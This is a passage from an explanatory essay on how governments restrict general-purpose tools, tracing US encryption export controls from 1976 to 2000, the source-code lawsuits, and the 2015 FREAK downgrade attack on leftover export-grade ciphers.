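# Restricting general-purpose tools: lessons from encryption export controls, content-scanning mandates and 3D-printed gun rules

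## How governments restrict a general-purpose tool

A general-purpose tool is a technology with so many lawful uses that a rule aimed at its misuse also affects ordinary users. Examples include encryption, messaging services, 3D printers and AI models. Encryption, for instance, protects bank transfers and medical records but also hides criminals' messages. Since the 1970s governments have repeatedly tried to restrict such tools, each time with rules that affected many people in order to stop a few. They have used export licences, demands for access to encrypted data, orders to scan private messages and bans on sharing design files.

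The usual legal term, "dual use", is narrower than "general-purpose". In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is in charge of dual-use export controls. Its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as terrorist, military or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications. The European Union's definition, as summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. Outside export law, people also use the term for anything with both lawful and harmful uses.

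An item can be dual-use without being general-purpose. Enriched uranium fuels power stations and, at higher enrichment, makes bombs, and nuclear materials are in the first category of the EU's dual-use list. But the only lawful holders are reactor operators, fuel makers and some research and medical facilities, so a government can identify them all and track what they hold. Production also requires an industrial plant. A very strict rule therefore hardly affects the general public. American law handles nuclear exports separately from ordinary trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* leaves reactor-related goods to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the technology for producing bomb-grade and reactor materials to the Energy Department. Encryption software, at the other extreme, is free to copy, and billions of people run it, mostly without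 noticing.

### Where a rule can apply

A government trying to prevent a harm can regulate the knowledge behind a tool, the tool as a product, or a particular use of it, or it can hold people responsible after they cause the harm.

American atomic energy law is the standard example of a rule on knowledge. Under its "born secret" provision, all information about atomic energy was classified from the moment it was created, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). A more familiar kind of rule restricts a product. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip for running AI systems, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That rule applies to the chip, so a buyer who wants it for weather forecasting faces the same restriction as one who wants it for an army.

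Other rules depend on how an item will be used. In the EU, an exporter needs authorisation even for an unlisted item if it is meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This applies to an ordinary unlisted pump going to a nerve-agent plant, but not to the same pump going to a dairy.

Some rules target the harm itself, and the convictions in the Bureau's annual report include one small example. In October 2024, a defendant received 14 months in prison in a case about drones sent to Mexico to help smuggle narcotics. The charge was conspiracy to distribute heroin and fentanyl, so the conviction did not require farmers who fly drones over their crops to change anything.

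A rule on knowledge applies at the earliest of these points and may prevent the harm altogether, but it also restricts students, teachers and competitors who will never hurt anyone. A law against trafficking restricts only traffickers, but it often takes effect after the damage is done. Governments keep intervening at the earlier points because, for some harms, such as a nuclear explosion, acting afterwards is too late.

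Any of these rules also needs a chokepoint, a step that users cannot easily avoid and that few enough parties control for officials to enforce the rule there. Advanced chips have one because only a handful of companies make the machines that produce them. But those companies are in several countries, and the Bureau concedes in its report to Congress that American controls on chipmaking equipment still do not match those of partners and allies. Physical products can also be diverted after they pass the chokepoint. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Much of the difficulty in controlling software, gun designs and AI models arises because files, unlike servers, have no weight or serial numbers.

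### Export licences and deemed exports

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send an item, software or knowledge abroad or to a foreign person. A licence usually covers a stated item going to a stated recipient. Most American exports do not need one, but the exporter has to work out whether a given sale does. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* (Export Administration Regulations), the answer depends on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

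Geologists use gravity meters to look for oil, but the instruments can also help a submarine or missile find its way. An exporter will find them on the Commerce Control List under entry 6A007, which gives national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a table with countries down one side and reasons for control along the top. An X where the destination's row meets the column for any of the listed reasons means that the sale needs a licence, unless a written exception covers it. Goods that are not on the list go into a residual class, EAR99, and generally need no licence unless the destination is under embargo or the buyer or purpose is forbidden.

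An exporter who needs a licence applies and waits. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the think tank CSIS, sets out the timetable. The Bureau has nine days for an initial review. It may then refer the application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. The departments involved are Defense, Energy and State, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Disagreements go to a committee and, if necessary, to a higher one. The Bureau must decide within 90 days or refer the matter to the president. Time the applicant spends answering questions does not count.

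In 2025 the Bureau processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days. In fiscal 2023 it averaged 38 days on nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85% of them, the trade paper Transport Topics reported in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. At that approval rate, most applicants get a licence, but only after a delay and after disclosing information about the export. The disclosure is a significant requirement in itself. EU exporters, for instance, must tell the authorities the end user, the country and the intended use, and keep records for five years.

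The system depends on exporters who have something to lose. They classify their own goods, and the Bureau checks the end use of only a small share. It made 1,840 end-use checks across 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. The Bureau also imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025. The prospect of a fine keeps large companies honest, but it is less clear what would deter an anonymous person with a laptop.

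The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Under the American regulations, release includes conversation and letting someone inspect equipment in a way that reveals the technology. If an engineer in Texas explains a controlled chip design to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, the company has exported the design to India. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. It therefore restricts whom a university laboratory or a software firm with staff from thirty countries can hire for projects that involve controlled technology.

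### Why published information is usually exempt

Information that anyone can get is mostly outside these controls. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the American rule, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it has been made available to the public without restrictions on passing it further, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, likewise exempts technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. The main international export-control groups use substantially the same definition as the American rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016).

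One reason is practical. A licence works by letting an official turn down a particular recipient, and public information has no particular recipient.

The other reason is a judgement that open research makes a country stronger. In its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), the Reagan White House accepted that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military ends and that universities were among its targets. It still directed that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, because American science depended on the free exchange of ideas. The directive rested partly on a 1982 National Academies study, which found that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union but little of it through universities or open publication. Where federally funded research did need secrecy, agencies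 were to use classification, and to decide on it before awarding the grant.

The Bureau kept the exemption when it revised its definitions in 2016, despite concerns from commenters. One observed that anyone who publishes controlled technology seems to free it from control by doing so. Another called internet posting a loophole, since the site might be obscure and the posting brief, and a third warned of deliberate abuse.

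It does have two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains under control, and so do files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, that someone has posted online in a form ready to feed into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. In both cases a machine can run the code or make the part with little further work. The regulations don't cover a printed book of encryption source code, but by default they do cover the same code on a disk. The distinction between knowledge and a product works well enough for gravity meters but is weakest for files like these, and courts and agencies have had to decide more than once which of the two such a file is.

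### Encryption and file matching

Encryption uses an algorithm and a key to turn readable data, the plaintext, into a scrambled form, the ciphertext. The National Research Council's *Glossary* (1996) describes the algorithm as "a mathematical procedure". The key is a secret number, and only those who have it can undo the scrambling, which is close to how NIST, the US standards institute, defines it. The algorithm can be public, and for the most widely used systems it is. An outsider who knows the algorithm still has to guess the key, and a longer key takes more guesses. A government that wants to read encrypted data must therefore get the key, find a flaw, make sure that keys are short enough to guess, or reach the data while it is unencrypted.

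Who holds the key decides who can read the message. With ordinary web encryption the service in the middle holds keys, and can read what passes through it and hand it to the police. With end-to-end encryption only the sender and the recipient hold them, so the company that carries the message has nothing readable to hand over. American export law contains a definition along these lines: the data must stay encrypted all the way between originator and recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it. (The definition is there because the Bureau does not treat sending unclassified technology abroad as an export if the sender has secured it this way and does not deliberately store it in certain countries. The regulators of encryption rely on it themselves.)

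Some engineers want a wider definition. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023) counts any third-party access to message content as a breach of what users expect, including software on the phone that checks a message before encrypting it. The document was a draft for the internet's main standards body and expired without becoming a standard. Such a check might meet the American legal definition as written, since the data would still travel encrypted and nobody else would hold a key. Much of the argument over scanning private messages depends on which definition one accepts.

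File matching is the simplest form of such a check. An organisation that has already identified a set of illegal files, typically child sexual abuse material (CSAM), uses a formula to compute a short fingerprint of each one, called a hash. A service then computes the hash of each file its users send and looks for it on the list. Changing a single dot in a picture changes an ordinary hash completely, so only exact copies match, while a perceptual hash tolerates small changes. Both kinds miss new images because they can only match files already on the list. The same software could search for a banned pamphlet, so a great deal depends on who compiles the list and who can inspect it. File matching also conflicts with end-to-end encryption, because the service, or a program on the user's device, must have the file in readable form to compute its hash.

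### What to ask of each case

Governments seldom measure whether restrictions of this kind work. US law requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to report every year on how its export controls affect threats to national security and American technological leadership, and on how consistent they are with other countries' controls. For fiscal 2025, the Bureau reported that the controls had "a positive impact" on both security and leadership, but the figures it supplied were mostly of penalties, seizures and convictions. These figures don't measure how many harmful shipments the controls prevented or missed, so the effect of most restrictions has to be inferred from other evidence.

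Judging a restriction requires knowing whom it stopped. An opportunistic actor, such as someone who sends illegal pictures through whatever app came with the phone, misuses a tool when that is easy and gives up or gets caught when it becomes harder. A determined actor, such as a foreign intelligence service, will put time, money or skill into getting around the obstacle. A rule can work well against one type and do nothing about the other, and a single total of arrests or blocked files does not show which. It also matters which type does most of the damage, and that varies from tool to tool.

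How easily a determined actor can get around a restriction depends on the available substitutes, such as a foreign product, an older version or something homemade. If people can download an equivalent from another country, the rule may do little more than send customers there. But substitutes take time to appear, so a control that eventually fails may still delay access for some years. The value of that delay depends on what the government does with it, and sometimes on whether anyone had a plan for using it.

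Restrictions also burden lawful users. Licence fees and waiting times are the easiest burdens to count. Lost foreign sales are harder to attribute to the rules. The hardest losses to measure are products that companies weakened to satisfy a rule, or never built, because would-be users do not know what they missed.

A restriction can also create new risks. A stored copy of an encryption key can be stolen, and a scanner built to find one kind of file can be used to search for another. These risks may surface long after the officials who wrote the rule have left office, or after the rule itself has ended.

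## US export controls on encryption, 1976 to 2000

Until the 1970s, governments and their armed forces were almost the only users of strong encryption. Two developments then made it available to everyone else. IBM designed a cipher with a 56-bit key, which the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect its own sensitive but unclassified data. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography", the paper that introduced public-key cryptography, as van Oorschot recounts in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*. Before that, two people exchanging secret messages had to agree on a key by some safe route, such as a courier. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key and keeps a second, mathematically related key private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private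 key can read it. This lets strangers communicate securely over an open line, which online commerce depends on.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, tried to restrain the new research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned the engineers' society IEEE that a conference talk by Hellman and other Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. The agency also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application from a professor at the University of Wisconsin. It hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing cryptography, but the committee proposed only that authors could send their papers to the NSA for comment if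 they wished, as Diffie and Landau recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005). (Diffie is the co-inventor of public-key cryptography and later supported one of the lawsuits against the controls, so this history is partly a participant's account.)

### Encryption as a munition

The government could not stop the research, but it could still control the sale of encryption products abroad. The Commerce Department licensed exports of dual-use goods, and the State Department licensed exports of arms on the US Munitions List. That list included encryption, along with tanks, radar and body armour. The encryption entry covered any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", including software used by banks as well as armies.

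The choice of list mattered a great deal. Commerce officials considering a dual-use export weighed whether the buyer could get the same thing from another country. Arms export law had no such provision, so the State Department could refuse a sale even if the customer would buy elsewhere. Each munitions licence also had to name a product and its final customer, but many software companies sold through resellers and did not know who those customers were. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would spend choosing even a large computer system.

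Officials had been able to separate civilian from military aircraft exports by judging each sale on the aircraft's fittings and its buyer. They allowed exports of the civilian Boeing 707, for example, even though military versions served as tankers and spy planes. Encryption software has no comparable fittings to distinguish civilian from military versions. Diffie and Landau point out that a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

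Officials settled on key length as a substitute, much as a gun law might use calibre. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to quickly approve exports of products that used either of two RSA algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. Anything stronger generally still needed a munitions licence, which took longer to get and was more likely to be refused.

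The government defended the controls as a way to protect intelligence gathering. A senior State Department official told the court in one of the lawsuits that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign targets to keep vital information from the United States. Armies had used encryption on battlefields and at sea, and terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too. The argument was serious because interception had long been important to American security, and helping targets hide their messages would have weakened it. It was harder to determine whether requiring export licences for American software could stop those targets from using encryption.

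### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, exposed one weakness of the system by releasing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program that used keys far longer than the export rules permitted. Copies spread over the internet, and a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year.

Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code, the human-readable text of the software, as a book. It used a typeface designed for scanners so that readers anywhere could scan the pages and rebuild the working program. The government did not try to stop the book, which would have required arguing in court that a university press needed a licence to publish.

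The investigation ended in 1996 without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book was part of the reason. Their guess is plausible, since a jury might well have wondered why Zimmermann should go to prison for distributing what bookshops could lawfully send abroad.

The government had no factory or shipment of PGP to inspect, and punishing its author would not have removed the copies already in circulation. The controls could therefore no longer keep strong encryption from a motivated person in another country. But PGP was a separate program that people had to find, install and learn to use. Most people used their email software and web browsers as supplied, and the controls still affected those products.

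### The move to the Commerce Department

Congress asked the National Research Council to study encryption policy, and the Council appointed a panel of sixteen experts, many of them former officials. Thirteen received security clearances. In 1996 the panel concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, although many opponents of the controls had expected a panel with so many former officials to support the government. It recommended making DES products easy to export and relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them.

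The administration made a more limited change in November 1996, when President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. An interim rule in the Federal Register (1996) put the order into effect at the end of December. Encryption was now legally a dual-use item, but the State Department staff who had handled it moved to Commerce with it. The new rules also denied encryption the exceptions available to other software for published programs, the results of fundamental research and products already available from foreign sources. Posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export.

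The administration also let companies export 56-bit products during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop "key recovery" systems, which would give the authorities a way to obtain users' keys. The government abandoned this arrangement early. In September 1998 it relaxed the rules on 56-bit products generally, but by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use.

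### Three lawsuits over source code

While the administration was adjusting its rules, three Americans challenged in court its power to require a license for publishing source code. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule requiring official permission before people speak. The plaintiffs argued that source code was speech, and the government replied that it was regulating what the code did.

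Phil Karn, a Qualcomm engineer acting on his own, tested whether the State Department treated printed code differently from code on disk. In February 1994 he asked the department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by the security expert Bruce Schneier that contains source code for several strong ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, which the department classified as a "defense article".

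In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn on every point. The judge held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List. Karn could still raise constitutional claims, but these also failed. The judge found the regulation of the disk "content-neutral", meaning that it was not aimed at particular ideas, and held that it met the more lenient test that courts apply to such rules. Karn appealed, but the move to the Commerce Department changed the rules under dispute, and the appeals court sent the case back. In January 2000 a further rule change allowed the export of published code like his, and he let the court dismiss the case as moot. He never obtained a ruling that the distinction between book and disk was unlawful, but in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (Karn, 2000) he wrote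 that he had got everything he wanted in practice.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the licensing system more broadly. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which produce fingerprints of data that are very hard to reverse. To show that this distinction made little sense, he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that used a hash function to encrypt messages. Snuffle did not include the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, the academic paper about it or a set of instructions in English. After he sued in February 1995, the department dropped its claim that the paper needed a licence.

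In April 1996 the district judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled that source code was speech for First Amendment purposes, the first such decision according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She later struck down the State Department's licensing rules and, in 1997, the Commerce Department's. The government appealed and lost by two votes to one in May 1999.

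The majority opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) rests partly on how cryptographers communicate. They exchange source code because it expresses a method more precisely than English does, much as mathematicians exchange equations. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can operate a computer without conveying information to anyone. The majority answered that people write source code to be read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. The majority concluded that expression does not lose its protection because it also has some practical function.

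The judges then found the licensing system unconstitutional for three reasons. Officials could refuse a licence simply because they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The 90-day deadline for a decision no longer applied if they referred an application to the president. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority called its holding narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. A licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review might therefore have survived.

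The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought his colleagues had mistaken an unusual use of encryption code for the normal one. He accepted that academics read it, but said most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in its ideas. He considered exporting it "more like conduct than speech". In Nelson's view, Bernstein could claim protection for his own academic work but could not use that claim to overturn the whole system of export controls. The dissent seems right about most users, but the rules also applied to scholars like Bernstein, and the government had offered no evidence to rebut his experts on how scholars used code.

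In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the court returned the case to Patel. In 2003 she ruled that Bernstein lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. A district judge decided that the code was more functional than expressive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read.

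But the Sixth Circuit did not strike down the controls. It held that courts should consider the code's function when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would directly and materially reduce that harm. The judges said national security could outweigh free speech, but the evidence before them did not settle whether it did in this case. They sent the case back to be reconsidered under the amended rules.

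Karn later counted two appeals courts as having held that source code was protected speech, but the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion, so only the Sixth Circuit's ruling still stood. None of the three cases produced a final ruling on whether the government may require a licence for publishing encryption source code when it can show a real security risk. They also did not settle the status of object code, which is what most users run. Each time the government changed its rules, the courts had less reason to decide these questions.

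### The rule of January 2000

In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would drop most of the controls. Under the new rule, which took effect on 14 January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor in whether a company could export a product.

The administration was under pressure from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that all five House committees with jurisdiction had passed a bill to relax the controls and a Senate committee had approved another, though neither went further. By changing the regulations itself, the administration avoided a statute that would have limited its discretion. Diffie and Landau add that Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would not be secure enough for them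 if manufacturers built it to satisfy the export rules.

Software had also become harder to control. The rules were designed for finished products from identifiable companies, but by the late 1990s scattered groups of volunteers were writing open-source programs, whose source code anyone may read and change. If an American open-source operating system was exported without encryption, a foreign programmer could easily add it.

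The 2000 rule based export controls on the type of product and its buyer instead of the strength of the encryption. "Retail" products, which companies sold widely and did not customise for each user, needed one government review. If the exporter heard nothing for thirty days, it could ship them. Companies could often sell other products to businesses, but not to governments. People who posted open-source encryption code only had to notify the Commerce Department.

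Equipment for protecting communications infrastructure did not qualify as retail. Diffie and Landau consider this a clever compromise, because national communication systems were the main target of American interception. The government largely stopped trying to control products that millions of people could copy and concentrated on a smaller number of large sales, where it could identify the buyer and a refusal might have some effect. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the remaining policy as requiring a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for exports of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

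European governments were loosening their rules at about the same time. Reports of Echelon, an American-led interception network, had persuaded many Europeans that they needed encryption to protect themselves against the United States. In June 2000 the EU announced that it would end controls on encryption exports between its members and to close trading partners. The United States adopted similar rules for the same countries in July.

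Encryption is still subject to American export controls, which even now distinguish printed source code from the same code on a disk.

### Foreign supply and lost sales

Opponents of the controls had long argued that foreign companies would supply whatever American companies could not. The most thorough evidence from the period is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey run from George Washington University. The team updated a database that had existed since 1993. To find products, they posted appeals to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web.

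Researchers identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain had the most, followed by Germany and Canada. At least 167 of the products used algorithms with longer keys than DES. Some of the researchers had also bought or downloaded foreign products over the years, and judged their average quality comparable to that of American ones.

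Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for a security company. Some of the growth in the count came from existing products that the researchers had newly found. But even if most of the 805 products counted had been poor or obsolete, a foreign bank or intelligence service would have had plenty of others to choose from.

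*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise when American and British officials were asking for access to encrypted phones and messages. Schneier wrote the textbook in Karn's case and had given evidence for Bernstein. The team collected about 600 products from suggestions by readers of his blog and newsletter, then searched app stores, software repositories and published lists for more. They found 865 products from 55 countries, including 304 from the United States and 112 from Germany. Of the 546 foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source.

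The researchers describe their total as a lower bound. They judged quality mostly from marketing material and their knowledge of the field, so the count is better evidence that alternatives existed than that they were secure. Very few products from 1999 were still on the list. The foreign total was also lower than in 1999, which the researchers attribute to the internet because it lets a single product reach customers everywhere.

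The 1999 survey listed encryption products, which shows that a determined buyer could find one. It does not show how many people used them, or what American companies would have sold, or included in their ordinary software, without the controls. Schneier and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence when they write that the survey showed export controls "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world.

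Several official bodies tried to assess the commercial damage. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA published a joint study, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise. It found that American software still dominated world markets and that all the major producing countries controlled encryption exports to some extent. Some foreign products were weaker than advertised, but customers could not check this. American companies therefore lost some sales when customers chose a foreign product because it appeared stronger.

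Two years later, a committee advising the Commerce Department was more worried. Its members came from industry, universities, law enforcement and other fields, and its working group called the harm to American industry "palpable". Many business customers, it reported, required encryption and would not consider a product without it. Its main example was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, which entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. By 1998 Brokat had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The controls had cost American companies sales of banking software as well as encryption.

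Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a product that worked around the American limit more directly. It routed traffic from 40-bit export browsers through its own programs, which used 128-bit encryption. Other foreign companies advertised that American products came with red tape and possibly weak security.

These examples show that American companies lost some business because of the controls, but not how much. Hoffman and colleagues counted products rather than lost sales, and left the economic analysis for later research. Brokat might have done well even without the controls. According to the joint study, American software still led the market in 1996, which suggests that most customers accepted weaker encryption or did not think about it.

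### What the controls delayed

Diffie and Landau argue that by the 1990s the government valued the controls at least as much for their effect inside the United States as for their effect abroad. No law restricted Americans' own use of encryption, and no one made a serious attempt to pass one. But a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Building a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else would have cost more, made it harder for the two versions to work together, and shown foreign customers that they were getting the inferior one. Many companies found it simpler to sell everyone the weak version. Adding strong encryption later was difficult, because designers need to build security into a system from the start.

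A National Research Council panel concluded in 1996 that the export rules were hampering the use of strong encryption in the United States. It considered widespread use inevitable in the long run, so the rules could only affect how soon that happened.

Delay could still be valuable to an agency that intercepted messages in bulk. Its equipment had a fraction of a second to decide whether a message was worth recording. When few people used encryption, an encrypted message stood out. If millions used it, even in a weak form, the agency would have far too much to store and sort. An email program that encrypted everything by default could cause that problem, while a few thousand PGP enthusiasts would not. This is also the best answer to the surveys of foreign products. In Karn's case, the government's lawyers argued that some source code on the internet was a far smaller threat than unlimited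 exports of finished software, and this account of interception supports their argument.

There is good evidence that the controls weakened some general-purpose software. In a joint study, the Commerce Department and the NSA acknowledged that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of such software. The agencies were defending the policy, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this effect. The rules also weakened a mass-market product, the 40-bit browsers. Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

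The controls' share of the delay is harder to determine. For much of those forty years, there was little civilian demand for encryption. Diffie and Landau write that encryption also spread slowly because it was technically difficult to fit into communication systems, required heavy spending at the start, and brought little benefit until nearly everyone had it. They argue that companies would have paid to make separate domestic versions if Americans had wanted security enough. In 2005, five years after the government had lifted most of the controls, they still called the share of the world's communications that encryption protected "minuscule". The controls were one cause among several, and probably had the most effect in the 1990s, when online commerce had created demand that the rules could hold back.

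The evidence that the controls stopped a capable adversary is much weaker. A foreign government or a well-funded criminal group could buy one of hundreds of foreign products, scan the PGP book or hire a cryptographer. Some may have used weak American software out of carelessness, and the NSA may have learned a great deal as a result. Records of what the agency read, and of how much it would have missed without the controls, are largely secret, so outsiders cannot weigh the benefit against the harm to companies and their customers.

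The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted the first call to restore the controls. Senator Judd Gregg proposed new limits on encryption a few weeks later, but dropped the idea after neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him. Diffie and Landau report no evidence that encryption had played a role in the intelligence failures before the attacks. They add that terrorism investigators seemed to learn more from who was calling whom, and from where, than from what people said. Officials had good reason to reconsider the 2000 rule after the attacks and chose to keep it, although one attack is not enough evidence to conclude that the rule did no harm to intelligence.

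## Deliberately weakened encryption and the attacks of 2015 and 2016

Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so a small difference in length makes a very large difference in strength. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, built a machine in 1998 that tested 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
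|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

The first row is the export limit of the 1990s. The time in the last row is billions of times the age of the universe.

RSA Data Security, which wanted to sell stronger products abroad, offered prizes to anyone who could find its test keys. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student found the 40-bit key in just under 3.5 hours and won $1,000, according to *Last nail for US crypto export policy* (Goldberg, 1997). The search used a cluster of university workstations and some other machines to try about 28 million keys a second, according to a list of such searches by the Cambridge researcher Richard Clayton. A group organised from Zurich, with about 1,200 machines, found the key a few minutes later. *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*, in The Independent,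 quoted an RSA spokesman as saying that exportable software was "so weak as to be useless". RSA had a commercial interest in saying so, but the student had just shown that the encryption would not stop anyone with access to a university's computers.

The 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard lasted a little longer. In July 1998 EFF's machine found one in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. The machine cost less than $250,000. Most of that went on one-time research and design, according to the chip company Rambus, so a second machine would have been cheaper. In January 1999, according to EFF (1999), the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers together reached 240 billion keys a second and found another 56-bit key in under 23 hours.

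Public-key systems need much longer keys, because an attacker has better methods than trying every possible key. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. The export rules limited RSA keys to 512 bits. Researchers first factored a number of that size in 1999, a few months before the government dropped most of the controls.

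### Why servers kept the weak modes

While the export controls were in force, Netscape designed SSL (later versions are called TLS), the protocol that secures connections to "https" websites. American servers had to communicate with both American browsers that used strong encryption and the weaker versions that Netscape could export, so SSL began each connection with a negotiation. The browser listed the combinations of algorithms and key lengths it could use, known as cipher suites, and the server picked one. The weak combinations, which American servers also supported, were called "export-grade" suites.

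After January 2000 the law no longer made these suites necessary, but it did not require anyone to remove them. TLS 1.1 formally deprecated them, and browsers stopped offering them. The code stayed in the software libraries that browsers and servers share, and many operators left the old modes on in case an old program still needed them. Email operators also assumed that bad encryption was better than none, because many mail servers send a message unencrypted if they cannot agree on a cipher, as Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) explain in *DROWN*.

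Experts were not very worried about export-grade encryption, because of three assumptions that failed in 2015. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Attack of the week* (Green, 2015) that they thought modern browsers would not request it, almost no servers offered it, and factoring a 512-bit key for every connection would be too much work.

### How an attacker forces a fallback

A browser and a server cannot encrypt their first messages because they have not yet agreed on a key. Someone who controls the network between them, such as the operator of a Wi-Fi hotspot or an internet provider, can replace a request for strong encryption in those messages with a request for export-grade encryption.

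The designers of SSL had anticipated tampering. At the end of the negotiation, each side sends a check value calculated from all the messages it has seen, and the connection fails if the two sides saw different messages. But the check value also depends on the secret they have just agreed on, so an attacker who breaks the weak key quickly enough learns that secret and can forge the check.

A browser should still have refused a weak key that it had not requested. Two attacks published in 2015, FREAK and Logjam, got past that defence in different ways.

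### FREAK

A team from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA found FREAK while testing TLS software for mistakes. In *A Messy State of the Union*, first published in 2015, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) describe sending programs valid messages in the wrong order and recording which ones the programs accepted. Several programs accepted a 512-bit export key in the middle of an ordinary connection. The affected browsers included Safari, Internet Explorer, Opera and some versions of Chrome.

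The attacker still had to factor the key, but not for each connection. Generating RSA keys takes computing time, so many servers made one export key when they started up and reused it for days. An attacker could download that key, factor it and attack any vulnerable browser that connected before the server restarted. Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania factored several such keys on rented Amazon computers. Each took about 7.5 hours and cost $104.

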